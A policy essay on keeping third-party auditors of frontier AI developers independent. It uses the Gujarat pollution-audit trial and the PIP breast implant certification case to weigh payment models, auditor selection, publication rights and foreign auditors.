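A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a more lenient one next year. Knowing that a harsh report could lose it the client can affect an auditor's work even if nobody offers a bribe. The owner of the *Erika* paid for the survey that kept the tanker in service, and most assessors of ships, chips and AI systems still depend on the companies they assess. It is usually hard to tell how much this distorts their findings, because nobody independent repeats the work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a group of economists arranged for independent checkers to repeat auditors' work.

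### The Gujarat pollution trial

From 1996, factories in Gujarat that could cause heavy pollution had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor was supposed to visit three times, measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater and smoke, and send the readings to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification.

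*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for a pollution audit, but a proper one at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000 rupees ($800). This gap was an early sign that the audit system was not working, since some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken.

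The economists and the regulator ran a trial in 2009 and 2010 with 473 factories, most of them in textiles. They left 240 under the ordinary system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one. The researchers assigned each factory in the new system an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

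Near the end of the trial, the colleges repeated readings at some of the factories audited under the ordinary system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

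The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Factories' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty factories under the ordinary system account for part of that difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimated fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

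Most of the drop in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of factories within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and her co-authors think honest reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them, because it saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for the worst polluters.

### What the trial can and can't separate

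The researchers chose at random which factories got the changes, so this is strong evidence that the changes worked as a package. It doesn't show how much each one contributed, because random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat checks began together. Reported pollution jumped when the researchers began paying auditors for accuracy in the second year, which suggests that this pay had its own effect, but they did not randomise it separately.

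They argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor who was paid more but never checked could keep the money and go on inventing readings. If the factory still chose the auditor, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with some checks. An auditor assigned at random but paid the old price could not afford to do the work.

The trial rules out the idea that the new system worked only by attracting more honest auditors, because several firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more accurately under the new one. Gujarat also already had certified auditors and compulsory rotation. This is a reason to doubt that codes of ethics, registers or accreditation schemes such as Singapore's will be enough for AI, since they leave the client in charge of hiring.

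Some parts of the trial would be easier to copy for AI than others. A second team could rerun a sample of an auditor's tests on a saved copy of the same model, and a regulator could pay the auditor a bonus if the scores matched. The regulator could not check a judgement about whether managers take safety seriously in this way, because there is no correct answer to compare it with. Scores might also match only because both teams used the same weak test. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as it would with a frontier developer.

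### The PIP breast implants

Changing who pays the auditor would not help much if the auditor had no duty to check what matters. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) appointed the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body and needed TÜV's certificate to sell breast implants in the EU. From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a different silicone gel from the one in its approved file. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and health authorities in several countries advised women to have the implants removed.

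TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) describes a sophisticated fraud in which PIP said it used only the approved gel, backed this up with detailed production records, and hid any evidence of other materials from the auditors. TÜV's job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. *PIP silicone breast implants*, a note by the law firm Noerr, reports that two German courts agreed that TÜV had to inspect the quality system and not the materials.

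PIP's accounts, which the auditors could read, showed that it was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. In 2004 it bought none. TÜV argued that this was hard to spot because PIP bought several gels, made several products and might have had gel in stock. That is a fair defence for a small shortfall, but a year without any purchases should have prompted questions.

One patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV in Germany for €40,000. Her case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), which held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But a notified body that saw evidence of a possible breach had to do whatever was necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court left compensation to national law.

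National courts then reached different results. Germany's federal court dismissed Schmitt's appeal in 2017. In another patient's case three years later, it found that a notified body was not liable under contract but could be liable on other grounds, according to MedTech Europe's *Judgement of the German Federal Court on the liability Notified Bodies* (2020).

In France, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence first cleared TÜV, but the country's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018, as Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains. In February 2021 the Aix court held TÜV responsible, which it described as a first for a French appeal court (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021). DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the judges ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women. The judges thought TÜV should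 have noticed "the obvious discrepancy" between the gel PIP bought and the implants it made.

France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned parts of several appeal rulings in May 2023 and sent the dispute to a court in Lyon, but it did not clear TÜV. In *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the judges held that the gel purchases, together with serious and recurring faults in areas such as sterilisation, justified a surprise visit. They criticised the Paris appeal court for dating the duty to make one only from September 2006, because the problem had appeared in the accounts earlier. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, report two 2024 rulings that again accepted the certifier could be liable.

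The criminal courts treated TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud, but a certifier can be both deceived and careless.

The auditors' independence was also in doubt. TÜV's French subsidiary carried out or took part in the audits. The Cour de cassation faulted the subsidiary's auditors for playing down the problems they found, for recommending that PIP keep its certificate, and for growing steadily closer to the company. The Paris court had noted that two of them also managed the financial side of the certification. TÜV replied that such facts did not prove a lack of independence.

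*EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) says the scandal heavily influenced the EU's revision of its medical device laws. The new regulation, adopted in 2017, required notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of their products.

For a frontier developer, the nearest equivalent of PIP's gel purchases is computing power. Suppose a company's declared training runs and customer services account for 60% of its chips' work last year. To notice the missing 40%, an auditor would need to see the electricity bills and chip records as well as the safety documents. The explanation may be innocent, such as small experiments, but the contract should give the auditor the right to ask for it, and to visit without warning if it makes no sense.

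### Who can get rid of a strict auditor

Brundage and colleagues want an auditor's payment never to depend on the audit's result, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work or continued access. In January 2026 they called for progress by the end of the year towards other ways of paying auditors. Several of them work for evaluators that could earn money from developers, which makes their concern more persuasive. But the developers that signed the White House accord are now hiring auditors themselves, under terms that do not define independence.

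| Arrangement | Who could replace or stop a strict auditor | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | The developer | Illinois audits from 2028 |
| Developers pay a levy but choose their own auditors | The developer | None for frontier AI |
| A regulator assigns auditors and pays them from a levy | The regulator | The Gujarat trial, though the researchers raised the money |
| Government runs the evaluator | Ministers, by cutting its budget, or the developer, by refusing access | Britain's AI Security Institute |
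| Donors pay | Donors, by withdrawing support, or the developer, by refusing access | METR |

A levy changes little if developers still choose their auditors. It could even make lenient audits cheaper for them, because the fund would pay. If a regulator also assigned the auditors, developers would lose their main means of putting pressure on them. If eight developers each needed a $1 million audit and a second team repeated a fifth of the work at the same rate, the fund would need $9.6 million a year. That is $1.2 million per developer, a small amount for companies with revenue above $500 million.

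Choosing the auditor would be harder than collecting the money. A developer could reasonably object if a regulator sent a firm with no experience protecting trade secrets. The regulator could address this by vetting several firms in advance and picking one at random for a term of perhaps three years. It would also need legal power to make the developer cooperate. Illinois has not given its attorney general the power to choose auditors, and a government in London or Seoul would struggle to impose its choice on a company in California.

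An evaluator with public funding, such as AISI, does not depend on fees. METR has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though the companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. Donors can fund work that no company would buy, but they can also lose interest, and some may own shares in the developers.

An evaluator funded by public money or donations still depends on the developer's permission to test its models. An institute whose influence comes from testing unreleased models has a lot to lose if a company stops sharing them. Control over access therefore gives the company influence over the institute, much as paying it a fee would, and only a legal right to access would remove that pressure.

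An auditor faces less conflict of interest when the payer needs accurate results. The Thai bank that had Vulcan test its assistant wanted to know about the faults because its own staff used the product. A hospital that hires a tester before buying a chatbot also wants to know about faults, whereas a supplier that wants a certificate to show customers mainly wants to pass. A government could therefore improve many assessments by having public buyers hire the testers and add the cost to the purchase.

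### Clients, consulting and careers

Other professions treat a client as a possible threat to an auditor's independence when the client provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's income. The world has about eight covered developers, so a firm that did only frontier audits would get more than 10% of its income from at least one client, even if it audited them all. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit.

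Other work would make an auditor less dependent on one client, but to keep a $1 million audit at 10% of its income, a firm would need another $9 million of business, equal to 360 tests the size of Vulcan's. PwC can manage that easily, but a specialist with 20 staff can't. A strict limit on the share of income from one client would therefore favour the large accounting networks. A regulator that wants specialists in the market might allow them a higher share for a few years and require them to publish it.

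Consulting for an audit client is easier to prohibit. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that helped design the safety controls it later tests, so it has to criticise its own work if it finds a serious flaw. Certifiers of AI management systems are already banned from this kind of consulting, and frontier auditors should be too. An auditor should still be able to tell a company what is wrong and recommend a repair, as long as another firm carries it out.

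Banning people who have worked for developers would do more harm, because those people know where problems are likely to be. Brundage et al. suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors while someone else leads the audit. Auditors may also hold shares in developers. Many frontier developers are private companies, so a former employee may not be able to sell their shares quickly, and an auditor with an ordinary pension may own a little of Google through an index fund. Public registers of auditors' financial interests would let readers of an audit judge the smaller conflicts.

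Long assignments create ties between auditors and their clients, even when the auditors own no shares. An AAL-3 lead auditor would spend years with one developer. PIP's auditors became less critical over a long relationship with the company. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes proposals to place outside assessors inside AI companies, which would give them better access but carry the same risk. A second team that had never worked with the company could recheck part of their findings each year.

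### Freedom to publish

An independent finding does the public little good if the developer can keep it secret. Developers and evaluators usually negotiate their contracts in private, and the public sometimes doesn't learn who did the work. OpenAI has published extracts from its agreements for pre-release testing. The AI Evaluator Forum's recommended standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

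Brundage and his co-authors would let a developer correct factual errors in a draft audit report and put its objections on record. The developer could then publish a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair. This would protect secrets without letting the developer choose only the flattering parts. The contract should also let the auditor report that the developer refused to provide evidence, and treat an unexplained refusal as a bad sign. Otherwise, a developer could withhold damaging evidence and leave only a harmless-looking gap in the report.

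Auditors may also stay quiet because they fear a lawsuit. A developer whose share price falls after a critical report has far more money for lawyers than the auditor that wrote it. Brundage and his co-authors propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. They warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. The PIP case supports that warning, since PIP went into liquidation and patients were left to seek compensation from TÜV.

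### Whether a foreign auditor is more independent

A foreign headquarters is by itself a weak safeguard against an auditor growing too close to its client. TÜV was German and PIP was French, but the people who visited PIP's factory worked for TÜV's French subsidiary and dealt with PIP for years. A Korean audit firm that opened an office in San Francisco could develop the same kind of closeness with its clients there.

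Basing the auditor abroad may help it resist pressure from the developer's own government. An American audit firm may depend on federal contracts or security clearances, and could hesitate to publish something that embarrassed the White House. A British or Singaporean firm has less reason to worry about that. AISI has shown some willingness to publish unwelcome results, as it did with GPT-6 Astra.

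But Washington can deal with a foreign auditor more easily, by denying it access to the model. The foreign auditor might then never get to write a report, whereas an American one under pressure might soften its report. A foreign auditor that depends on voluntary access may also censor itself to avoid losing that access. Its independence would be more convincing if it published the terms of its access and announced when a developer or government had withdrawn it.

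The auditor's own government can also be a problem, because it may be seeking investment from the companies under review. A minister who hopes that an American developer will build a data centre in Wales may not welcome a damaging report on that developer from a British institute. Ministers could reduce the temptation to interfere by giving the institute a multi-year budget, a board outside the department that promotes AI, and a legal right to publish.

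Several countries could also share the choice of auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body to oversee auditors, with board members whom several governments could appoint and remove. If Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea set one up, it could draw each auditor at random from a shared list and exclude firms from the developer's country. No single ministry could then steer work to a favoured auditor or punish a critical one. Developers would still have to agree to take part, or the governments would have to make participation a condition of selling to their public services.

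Foreign buyers also need a remedy if the auditor is careless. In the 2023 decision, the Cour de cassation held that women and distributors outside the EU could claim compensation too, because the European mark on the implants inspired trust abroad. The claimants included women in Venezuela and Colombia. An audit firm that sells its reports abroad could face similar claims from places where it has never worked. A small firm might need insurance that costs more than its fee, but without cover its promise to foreign customers would be worth little if it missed a serious fault.
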